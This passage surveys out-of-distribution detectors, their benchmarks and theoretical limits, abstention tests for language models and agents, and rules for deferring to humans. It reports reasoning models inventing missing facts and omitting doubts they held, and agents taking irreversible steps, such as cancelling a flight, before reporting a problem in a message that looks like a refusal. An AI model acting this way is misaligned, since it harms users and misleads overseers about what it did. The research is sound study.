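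r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

If even the *k*-th nearest neighbour is far away, the detector flags the input. Sun and colleagues used a *k* of 50 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 200 for a version with a hundred. With a *k* of 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training example could make everything near it look familiar. Sun and colleagues also found that distances between an ordinary classifier's features did not work well without the rescaling.

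A nearest-neighbour detector has to keep the features of the training data and search them for every input. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the search by measuring diversity. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct items in a collection, so a hundred near-identical pictures score about 1. Their detector estimates how much the score of each class would rise if the new input joined it:

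Δ_c(x) = log V(class c with x) − log V(class c)

It then adds up these rises, giving most weight to the classes to which the classifier assigns high probability. For each class, it needs to store only the features' main direction and a number for its strength. 1% of the training data was enough to estimate both.

A network learns features that are useful for its training task. A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to represent wings, so its features for an airplane may resemble those for a cat. This is part of why Li and colleagues argue that detectors that rely on these features answer the wrong question.

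### Large pretrained models and intermediate layers

A network trained on a much wider range of pictures should have features for wings. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the nearest-neighbour method to DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. With no further training, the method worked about as well as much more elaborate detectors. Further training on the familiar classes made detection worse on three of four test sets, perhaps because the network lost some features that those classes did not need.

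A detector built on a model that handles both pictures and text can use a list of class names instead of training examples. OpenAI's CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors that point in similar directions when a picture and caption match. An engineer writes a caption for each familiar class, such as "a photo of a dog". The detector measures how well a new picture matches each caption, puts the results through a softmax, and flags the picture if the highest value is low.

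Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, extended this method to CLIP's intermediate layers. They passed each layer's features through the model's final projection, as if the network had stopped there, and computed a score for each layer. Single intermediate layers mostly performed worse than the last one. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers worked better than using the last layer alone, though some models gained very little. In some larger models, adding too many layers made detection worse.

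One way to choose the layers without any unfamiliar pictures is to try many combinations on familiar pictures and keep the one whose scores are most concentrated, as measured by entropy. This is a rule of thumb, since a detector that gave every picture the same score would have perfectly concentrated scores and detect nothing. The rule works only if unfamiliar pictures get different scores, which familiar pictures can't confirm.

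Here, "unfamiliar" means only that something is missing from the engineer's list of captions. CLIP's training data almost certainly included airplanes, so success in flagging pictures of them doesn't show that the detector would detect something absent from that data.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training several networks on the same task from different random starting points and combining their predictions. The training data push the networks towards similar answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers may differ. Five versions of the reordering program might set targets near 100 packs for a normal Tuesday, but targets anywhere from 60 to 240 for a day unlike any in the records. The spread of the targets can serve as the score.

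For classifiers, a common measure of disagreement among M networks uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share:

disagreement = H(average of the M predictions) − average of the M entropies

Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99. Their average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056. The disagreement is the difference, about 0.64. If both networks had predicted 50–50, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The measure therefore distinguishes a blurry picture, for which every network's prediction is uncertain, from a picture for which the networks make conflicting predictions. It fails to detect inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake, which is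 quite possible when they share training data.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Another approach is to estimate directly how probable an input is. A generative model learns the distribution of the training data well enough to produce new examples, and many such models can also calculate a likelihood p(x) for any input. A detector could then flag inputs with a low log p(x).

Models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, so using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs worked worse than guessing. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs like the training set, and suggested that the models were capturing the images' low-level statistics more than their content.

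The most likely single outcome may almost never happen. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But so many sequences have about 75 heads that almost every run is one of them. Statisticians call these sequences the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed flagging inputs outside the typical set, whether their likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

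Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the models are wrong about the house numbers. Nobody would expect ever to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, so the true likelihood of one should be zero.

Zhang and colleagues show how small the error could be. Suppose there are a million equally likely images of animals, which are familiar to the model, and 10,000 unfamiliar images of house numbers. A model that mistakenly moves 1% of its probability to the house numbers gives each of them a probability of 0.000001 and leaves each animal with 0.00000099. It still produces animals 99% of the time, yet it rates every house number as more likely than any animal. On this view, checking for typicality can help because it corrects for the model's mistake. Zhang and colleagues can't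 prove that the true likelihood of house numbers is zero, but their account explains how a model that never produces them could rate them so highly.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't compare likelihoods. It uses models that turn random noise into images by a reversible process. Running the process backwards on a familiar image should produce something that looks like ordinary random noise. The detector flags the image if it doesn't.

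### Training on sample outliers

The detectors so far learn nothing about unfamiliar inputs in advance. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors with a large extra collection of outliers. For a classifier with K classes, the usual version minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x) over outliers

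The first part rewards the right answer *y* on familiar inputs. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, on an outlier, and λ sets the weight of this second part. Liu and colleagues' version uses energy, and penalises familiar inputs with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. They took their outliers from 80 million small pictures collected from the web, after removing anything that also appeared in the familiar data.

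Hendrycks and colleagues report that the training also helps detect kinds of outlier that were not in the collection. It probably helps most with outliers that resemble those in the collection. A shop could train its program on other shops' records of floods and strikes, which might help it detect a blizzard. It is much less clear whether those records would help with a pandemic.

### Thresholds and false alarms

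Practitioners usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no unfamiliar examples, but it causes a false alarm on one familiar input in twenty. Papers often report "FPR95", the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass at this setting. FPR stands for false positive rate, a confusing name because "positive" here means familiar. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar input that the detector misses, not a false alarm.

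AUROC measures a detector without fixing a threshold. Suppose three familiar inputs score 9, 8 and 4 for familiarity, while two unfamiliar ones score 5 and 3. There are six ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, and the familiar input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Neither measure takes account of how rare new inputs are. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is new, and that a detector catches 95% of new inputs with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it will on average raise 0.95 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500 false ones:

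0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.002

Only about 0.2% of the detector's alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly 0.01% without the detector catching fewer new inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this and also reported a measure that depends on the share of alarms that are right. But that measure also depends on the mix of inputs in the test. In one of their tests, two thirds of the inputs were unfamiliar, and with that mix about 97% of the example detector's alarms would be right.

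The calculation treats each input separately, but a panic changes many at once. A shop with 1,000 products and a 5% false alarm rate should expect about 50 alarms on an ordinary day. If it gets 300 one morning, something has probably changed, even though no single alarm means much. Counting alarms is less useful if they also cluster on ordinary days, as they might in a heatwave, and it doesn't help with an event that affects only one product.

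### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that any detector that judges one input at a time does no better than chance against some kinds of unfamiliar input, even if it knows the training distribution exactly. For example, suppose a program orders stock based only on the day of the week, and the five weekdays are equally common in its records, so each has a likelihood of 0.2. Then the clock breaks and labels every day "Tuesday", so the program orders the wrong stock on the other four days. Every input still has a likelihood of 0.2, so a detector that uses a likelihood threshold flags faulty inputs exactly as often as correct ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5. Checking a whole week of inputs together would reveal the fault, because they would all be "Tuesday".

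The same trick works against any score, because a score reduces a complicated input to one number. A shift that only swaps inputs for others with the same score leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The proof assumes only that a non-negligible share of inputs cannot be identified exactly from their scores.

Detectors are still useful despite this limit. They miss different kinds of input, so one that misses the broken clock may catch a flood, and the proof doesn't imply that the shifts a detector misses are common. If unfamiliar inputs never overlap with possible familiar ones, a detector with perfect knowledge of the training distribution would separate the two completely, because every unfamiliar input would have a likelihood of zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to state which kinds of unfamiliar input they want to catch, but by definition nobody can do this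 for an unknown unknown.

Real detectors must learn the training distribution from examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this can succeed. They consider a collection of cases, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one, and a set of rules that a detector could learn, such as those a given network can represent. They call detection learnable if some training method that uses only familiar data approaches the best rule in the set as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every case in the collection.

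If the collection contains every possible case, detection is not learnable, except with a trivial set of rules. One obstacle is that the same input can come from either source, but detection can fail even without such overlap. Suppose a program has recorded temperatures of 21.36 and 21.38 degrees, and a reading of 21.37 arrives. It could belong to the same process or to a different one that fills the gap, and more records would shrink such gaps without closing them. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the rules have limited complexity, can flag any given input, and include some that accept infinitely many inputs. Typical neural networks satisfy all three conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

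Detection is provably learnable under some conditions. If the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough network can learn to tell them apart. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but so large that this result probably guarantees little for any realistic amount of data. When the familiar data can come from only a few known distributions, detection is learnable if and only if each one has a single rule that is nearly the best possible both for the familiar inputs and for every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them.

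The most useful assumption is that a gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Suppose every unfamiliar temperature is more than 2 degrees from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within 2 degrees of a recorded temperature and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as more temperatures are recorded. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that this works in general, although the amount of data needed may depend on the case unless the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size. The paper also proves that detection is possible without a gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and one of them is smooth to a known degree. If the only assumption is that they don't overlap, detection is impossible even when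 the detector may use any rule and as much data as each case requires, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

Familiar data alone can't show whether a gap separates it from new inputs, because the size of the gap depends on inputs that haven't arrived yet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties such as this gap. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable, with suitable rules, for pictures that differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They regard it as an open question whether detection is learnable when the new inputs closely resemble the old ones.

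## Benchmark tests of detectors and of language models that should abstain

Theory does not establish how well detectors work when new inputs closely resemble old ones. Researchers measure this with benchmarks that treat one collection of images as familiar data and other collections as unfamiliar data. The results depend heavily on which collections they choose. Language models need a different kind of test, because hardly anyone can say what is missing from their training data.

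### How an OOD benchmark works

To build a benchmark, researchers train a classifier on a dataset such as CIFAR-10 and hold back some of its images. They choose other datasets whose classes don't overlap with the first, and mix each one separately with the held-back images. The detector scores every image in the mixture, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate the held-back images from the others.

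Pasarkar and Dieng tested their diversity-based detector on OpenOOD, a benchmark that sorts unfamiliar collections into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near collections are two other sets of small photographs of everyday things, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Near cases are harder because they share more with the familiar data. For example, a photograph of a wolf can have the same fur, legs and grassy background as one of a dog. A handwritten digit differs from the dog photograph in almost every respect, so nearly any score will separate them.

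They also compared twelve detectors on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The table gives the AUROC for three of them, averaged over three networks:

| Unfamiliar collection | Type | Largest probability | Nearest neighbours | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | near | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| NINCO | near | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| iNaturalist | far | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
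| Textures | far | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The Vendi detector beats the largest-probability detector, which dates from 2016, on all five collections. But it missed 76% of the pictures in SSB-Hard and 13% of the nature photographs in iNaturalist when the threshold was set to pass 95% of familiar pictures. The nearest-neighbour detector was the best of the twelve on textures but only slightly better than chance on SSB-Hard, where another detector had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than chance. Ten years of work have raised the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.93 when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data.

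Features from a large pretrained model help detectors a lot. Zhao and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, it had an average AUROC of 0.92 on four unfamiliar collections. A version that they trained further, with several sub-networks that each specialise in a group of classes, reached 0.96, and 0.98 when the familiar data had only a hundred classes.

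Their results also complicate the distinction between near and far, because a collection that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Without further training, DINOv2 missed 29% of the pictures in the four ordinary collections, but only 9% of those in NINCO and another collection that the researchers had included as especially challenging.

### Detectors that measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong thing. Some measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and others use class scores to measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to give. The user wants to know whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and an input can pass both tests and still be new.

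Li and colleagues' simplest example is a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A different measure of distance probably wouldn't have helped much, since the features contained so little information about the difference between cats and dogs.

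A three-class classifier is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all thousand ImageNet classes. They trained an "oracle" to measure how much information the features contained. The oracle was a simple linear classifier that learned from the features of pictures labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with these labels, which no real detector gets, it could not fully separate the two kinds when tested on new pictures from the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, because no detector can use information that the features lack. But the test sets a limit only for linear rules, and a more flexible oracle might have done better.

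Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they had no way to select the features that mattered. A network computes hundreds or thousands of features, and only a few distinguish any particular kind of unfamiliar picture. The rest add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for the collection they were testing, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.1 on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose these combinations. In one network, the best combinations for a near collection called ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs.

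Detectors that use class scores can flag familiar pictures as unfamiliar and miss pictures that are unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several things at once, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, so more than one label fits and the classifier's confidence in any one of them can be low. The AUROC for telling such familiar pictures from the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. A classifier can also assign high confidence to a kind of object that was not in its training data. In a small network trained on cars and trucks, the confidence scores for dogs looked just like those for trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three collections of unfamiliar pictures, the largest-probability detector missed an average of 66.5% of those pictures at the usual threshold.

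Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network was 96% accurate on familiar data, but detectors based on its class scores missed about 95% of the sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. This is less worrying than it looks because those pairs involved the same task and the same three possible answers, so the network may have classified many of them correctly.

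### Ensembles, outlier training and larger models

An ensemble flags inputs on which its networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures how much the networks still have to learn from the familiar data. With unlimited records of ordinary weeks, every version of the shop's program would learn the same rule, so they would all agree about a lockdown too, even though lockdowns would be just as possible as before.

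To test this, they trained the last layer of a network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and calculated how uncertain its parameters remained. Detection got worse as they added training data, until the method did about as badly as a single network. The last layer has relatively few parameters, so they are easy to estimate precisely. A full network has far more, so an ensemble of full networks would probably keep disagreeing for longer as data is added. The objection still shows that disagreement is at best an indirect sign of novelty.

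Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else" and train it on examples of that class. Li and colleagues did this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It did not reliably catch hamsters (which are more like porcupines) or mice.

Outlier training, which teaches a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of sample outliers, improved detection on most of the test collections. It didn't help with handwritten digits, perhaps because they look so unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures. A shop might accept that loss in exchange for better detection if a false answer were very expensive.

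Detection generally improves with larger models trained on more data, which compute richer features, but progress was slow on near cases. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector for each model always did worse than the oracle.

Generative models don't use a classifier, but a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, and using its likelihoods to detect unfamiliar readings gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred on −100 describes the familiar data very badly but gives an AUROC of about 0.92, because it rates higher readings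 as less likely and the unfamiliar readings happen to be higher. If the unfamiliar readings had centred on −2 instead, the same model would have scored 0.08.

The right detector therefore depends on what kind of novel input will appear and on what counts as novel. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the dogs come in a thousand breeds and the cats in ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as a hundred times less likely than a typical cat, though neither is new. Someone who wants to detect other species needs a model that ignores breeds. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but they don't offer a general method for doing so.

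### Where detectors are still useful

A detector can be useful even if it measures something other than novelty, as long as what it measures usually accompanies novelty. A thousand-class network has to learn many more features than one that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks, and some of those features will also respond to new kinds of object. Pasarkar and Dieng's AUROC of 0.97 on nature photographs is a strong result. Many practical faults, such as a dirty camera lens or a form scanned upside down, also produce inputs far from the training data, and a detector that catches most of them may be well worth having.

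Li and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes get reasonable results and that extensive pretraining helps. Pasarkar and Dieng warn that detectors are not complete safety solutions and recommend combining them with monitoring and human oversight. So the two sides disagree more about what to do next than about the figures. Improving today's scores is sensible if most surprises resemble the far collections, but if most resemble the near ones, even the best detectors will miss many of them.

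Panic buying is closer to a near case, since the inputs may all look ordinary on the first morning. The weaker benchmark figures are therefore probably a better guide to such events than the stronger ones. Even the weaker figures may be too optimistic, because a picture of a new object shows the object, while the first morning's inputs may contain no sign of the panic.

### Questions that language models should not answer

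It is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a language model. Its training data may include much of the public web, outsiders usually can't inspect all of it, and a question can be new even if every word and fact in it appeared in training. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about concepts that do not exist, and reports that a model's behaviour on these reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

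*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates a model's errors to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. It builds on the work of Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something never seen before by the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least 20% of such facts wrong after its initial training. The estimate assumes that future questions come from the same source as past ones, so it can measure how much a model has missed from that source but can't predict a change in it.

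Most tests avoid the question of what was in the training data and ask whether a model declines questions that have no definite answer. The best known is described by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those in which "I don't know" was sometimes the right response, and added modified mathematics and science questions. The result covers 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions, grouped into six situations:

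| Situation | Why the model should abstain |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants |

One example is a user who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. To make unanswerable mathematics problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, so a model might see only "How many apples are left?" It could abstain by saying it didn't know, pointing out what was missing, or giving a partial answer with a warning. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and agreed with human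 labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mainly measuring the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. Abstention was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

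Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The most surprising result was that two of them had a rate of correct abstention 24% lower on average than the ordinary models from which they were made, although they were more accurate on answerable problems. They often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them think for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

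Two pairs of models are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. But they found a similar effect in Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded the model for answers a program could check. The reasoning models also expressed doubts in their notes that they left out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. If this is right, the problem lies at least partly in what training rewards, and might be easier to fix than real ignorance. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped considerably.

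Only the "stale" questions resemble an unprecedented event, because they concern changes in the world after the model was trained. A model that learned to ask for a missing weight, an everyday omission that any vet would notice, would not necessarily detect that a pandemic had begun. On one set of stale questions, models that gave more correct answers to the answerable questions tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones.

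### Newer tests of agents and robots

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent may discover a reason to stop halfway through a task, when it has already changed something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair consists of a normal task and a copy with one detail altered so that the agent should not go ahead, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or contradictory records. An agent gets credit only if it completes the normal task and stops on the altered one. Always acting and always refusing therefore both score zero, and deciding at random whether to act can't beat 25% on average.

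The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the models got fewer than half. These scores are lower than success rates on single tasks would be, because a model must get both tasks in a pair right. An agent that was right on 77% of each kind of task, independently, would get about 59% of the pairs. Still, skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at stopping, so agents may not get better at stopping just by becoming more capable.

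Some agents recognised the problem too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one might cancel first, find that it couldn't rebook as asked, and then report the difficulty. Its final message would look like a responsible refusal, but the traveller would have no flight. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the record of what each agent did as well as what it wrote.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that plan actions for robots, using 6,069 instructions paired with images. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models did about as well as smaller ones, and more reasoning reduced abstention. These results support AbstentionBench's finding with newer models and a very different task, though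 again within a single family.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models abstain too rarely because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 out of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 400 and scores 600. The other guesses on those 400, gets 80 right, and scores 680, so it ranks higher despite giving 320 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, "I don't know" might still earn less than a fair answer containing invented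 facts.

They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The threshold *t* is therefore the confidence above which it pays to answer:

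| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the cautious model in the example still scores 600. The guessing model loses 960 points for its errors and ends up with −280.

The arithmetic is indisputable, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. The drop in abstention after Tülu 3's last training stage fits the theory, since that stage rewarded correct answers. But developers can reward abstention in training regardless of how public benchmarks score it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to reply "I don't know", using prompts that each include a sentence indicating how much an abstention is worth.

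Stating the penalty may not change existing models' behaviour enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises a later experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected the models far more than the stakes did. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold had little effect on their decisions. Larger models seem to do better, but a high abstention rate does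 not prove that a model is basing its decisions on how likely it is to be correct.

Moon also tested a separate rule that decided for the model whether to answer or abstain. The rule corrected the model's estimated chance of being right, using questions with known answers, and then compared it with the threshold. When the correction came from the same mix of questions as the test, the rule clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. When the correction came from one set of trivia questions and the test used another, the rule did worse than the instruction at 0.75. Even this modest change of source made the estimates less useful.

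An unprecedented event is likely to cause the same problem on a larger scale. A penalty for errors makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but a model that is 95% confident in an outdated fact will answer at any threshold in the table. The shop's program has a more basic problem because its objective gives it no credit for calling the manager. Adding a penalty for bad orders and an option to refer orders to the manager would make caution worthwhile when the program's estimates were uncertain, but they might not be uncertain on the first morning of a panic.

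### Surprises chosen in advance

Researchers choose a benchmark's unfamiliar data in advance, and an experiment by Li and colleagues shows roughly how much this matters. When they selected features knowing which unfamiliar dataset the Mahalanobis detector would face, its AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

Developers of detectors try not to use such knowledge. Pasarkar and Dieng adjusted their detector's settings on pictures of random noise, so that the test collections would not influence them. They acknowledge that noise may not represent the inputs a detector receives in use. But researchers have published results on the same few collections for years, and a method that does badly on them is less likely to attract attention. Some of the progress may therefore be specific to those collections, even if no researcher has cheated.

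Pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, which developers had used to pretrain some of the networks that Li and colleagues tested. Those networks had therefore already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar objects, and they were much better than the others at flagging the pictures, though about equally accurate on familiar ones. Such earlier exposure is difficult to rule out for any published test when models are trained on much of the web.

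Liu and colleagues built a program that generates new tasks on demand, which makes it harder for agents to benefit from having seen the old ones. Every new task still belongs to one of eight categories of trouble that the researchers listed in advance.

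## How systems act once a situation is unfamiliar: rules and experiments

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if the system then does something better than carry on as usual. It can decline to decide, hand the decision to a person, switch to a preset action, plan for the worst case, or try to learn how the new situation works. Each option has drawbacks, and an unprecedented event can undermine any of them.

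### Declining, deferring and falling back

The standard rule for declining comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. He analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a refusal costs *c*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average. The machine should therefore answer only when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, which means

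*p* > 1 − *c*

If the penalty for refusing to answer is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers sets the same kind of threshold for language models.

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule that uses them has a lower average loss. But the rule discards many correct answers. About nine in ten answers just below a 90% threshold are right, so refusing a hundred of them prevents about ten errors and discards about ninety correct answers. Like the penalty, the rule can't prevent confident mistakes.

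Each refusal can also do more harm when the program makes more of them, because a manager who gets three hundred referrals in one morning can't give each the attention she would give to three.

Handing a decision to a person works if the person knows something that the system doesn't. The manager has probably heard about the pandemic, which may not show up in the program's inputs. Asking her takes up her time and delays the decision, and some decisions can't wait. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may also fail to recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never have chosen those actions herself. It is probably safer to ask the manager what to order than to ask her whether the program's order looks all right, though it takes her longer.

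A fallback can be very fast because it doesn't require the system to understand the event. The shop's program might simply repeat last week's order. But the designer chooses the fallback in advance, and it has to be tolerable in situations nobody foresaw. A robot lawnmower can usually stop safely, but an aeroplane in flight can't. For a shop, ordering nothing also has consequences. Repeating last week's order during a panic would leave the shelves empty by ten in the morning, and fallbacks have failed in real systems too.

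### Planning for the worst plausible world

Inverse reward design makes a robot plan for the worst plausible objective. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's proof instead plans for the worst plausible world. It keeps a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it goes down the list from the most probable model and keeps models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level of pessimism, β. It then follows the plan

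argmax over π of (min over ν of V_ν(π))

V_ν(π) is the expected future reward from plan π if model ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each plan, the agent finds the lowest V_ν(π) across the models it kept, then picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the shop's program is considering a new, cheaper supplier:

| World-model | Probability | Score with usual supplier | Score with new supplier |
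|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier delivers on time | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| New supplier delivers late | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Usual supplier takes offence and cuts the shop off | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

A program that maximised its average score would switch to the new supplier, which averages about 0.85. At a β of 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only the top two models, whose probabilities add up to 0.97. The new supplier's lowest score under those models is 0.6, so this agent switches as well. At a β of 0.98, it has to keep all three models and the new supplier's lowest score falls to zero, so the agent stays with the usual supplier.

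An agent this cautious would never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before each action, the agent randomly draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor's behaviour, each according to its probability. It then calculates the score X that the modelled mentor would get in that world. If X is higher than the agent's own worst-case score Y plus a random positive amount Z, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever Y is zero.

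In the example where β is 0.98, Y is 0.5. If the agent draws the first world-model and a mentor who would switch, X is 0.9, so the agent defers when Z is below 0.4. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, that happens one time in five. The manager therefore sometimes gets a chance to try the new supplier, and the agent learns from the result.

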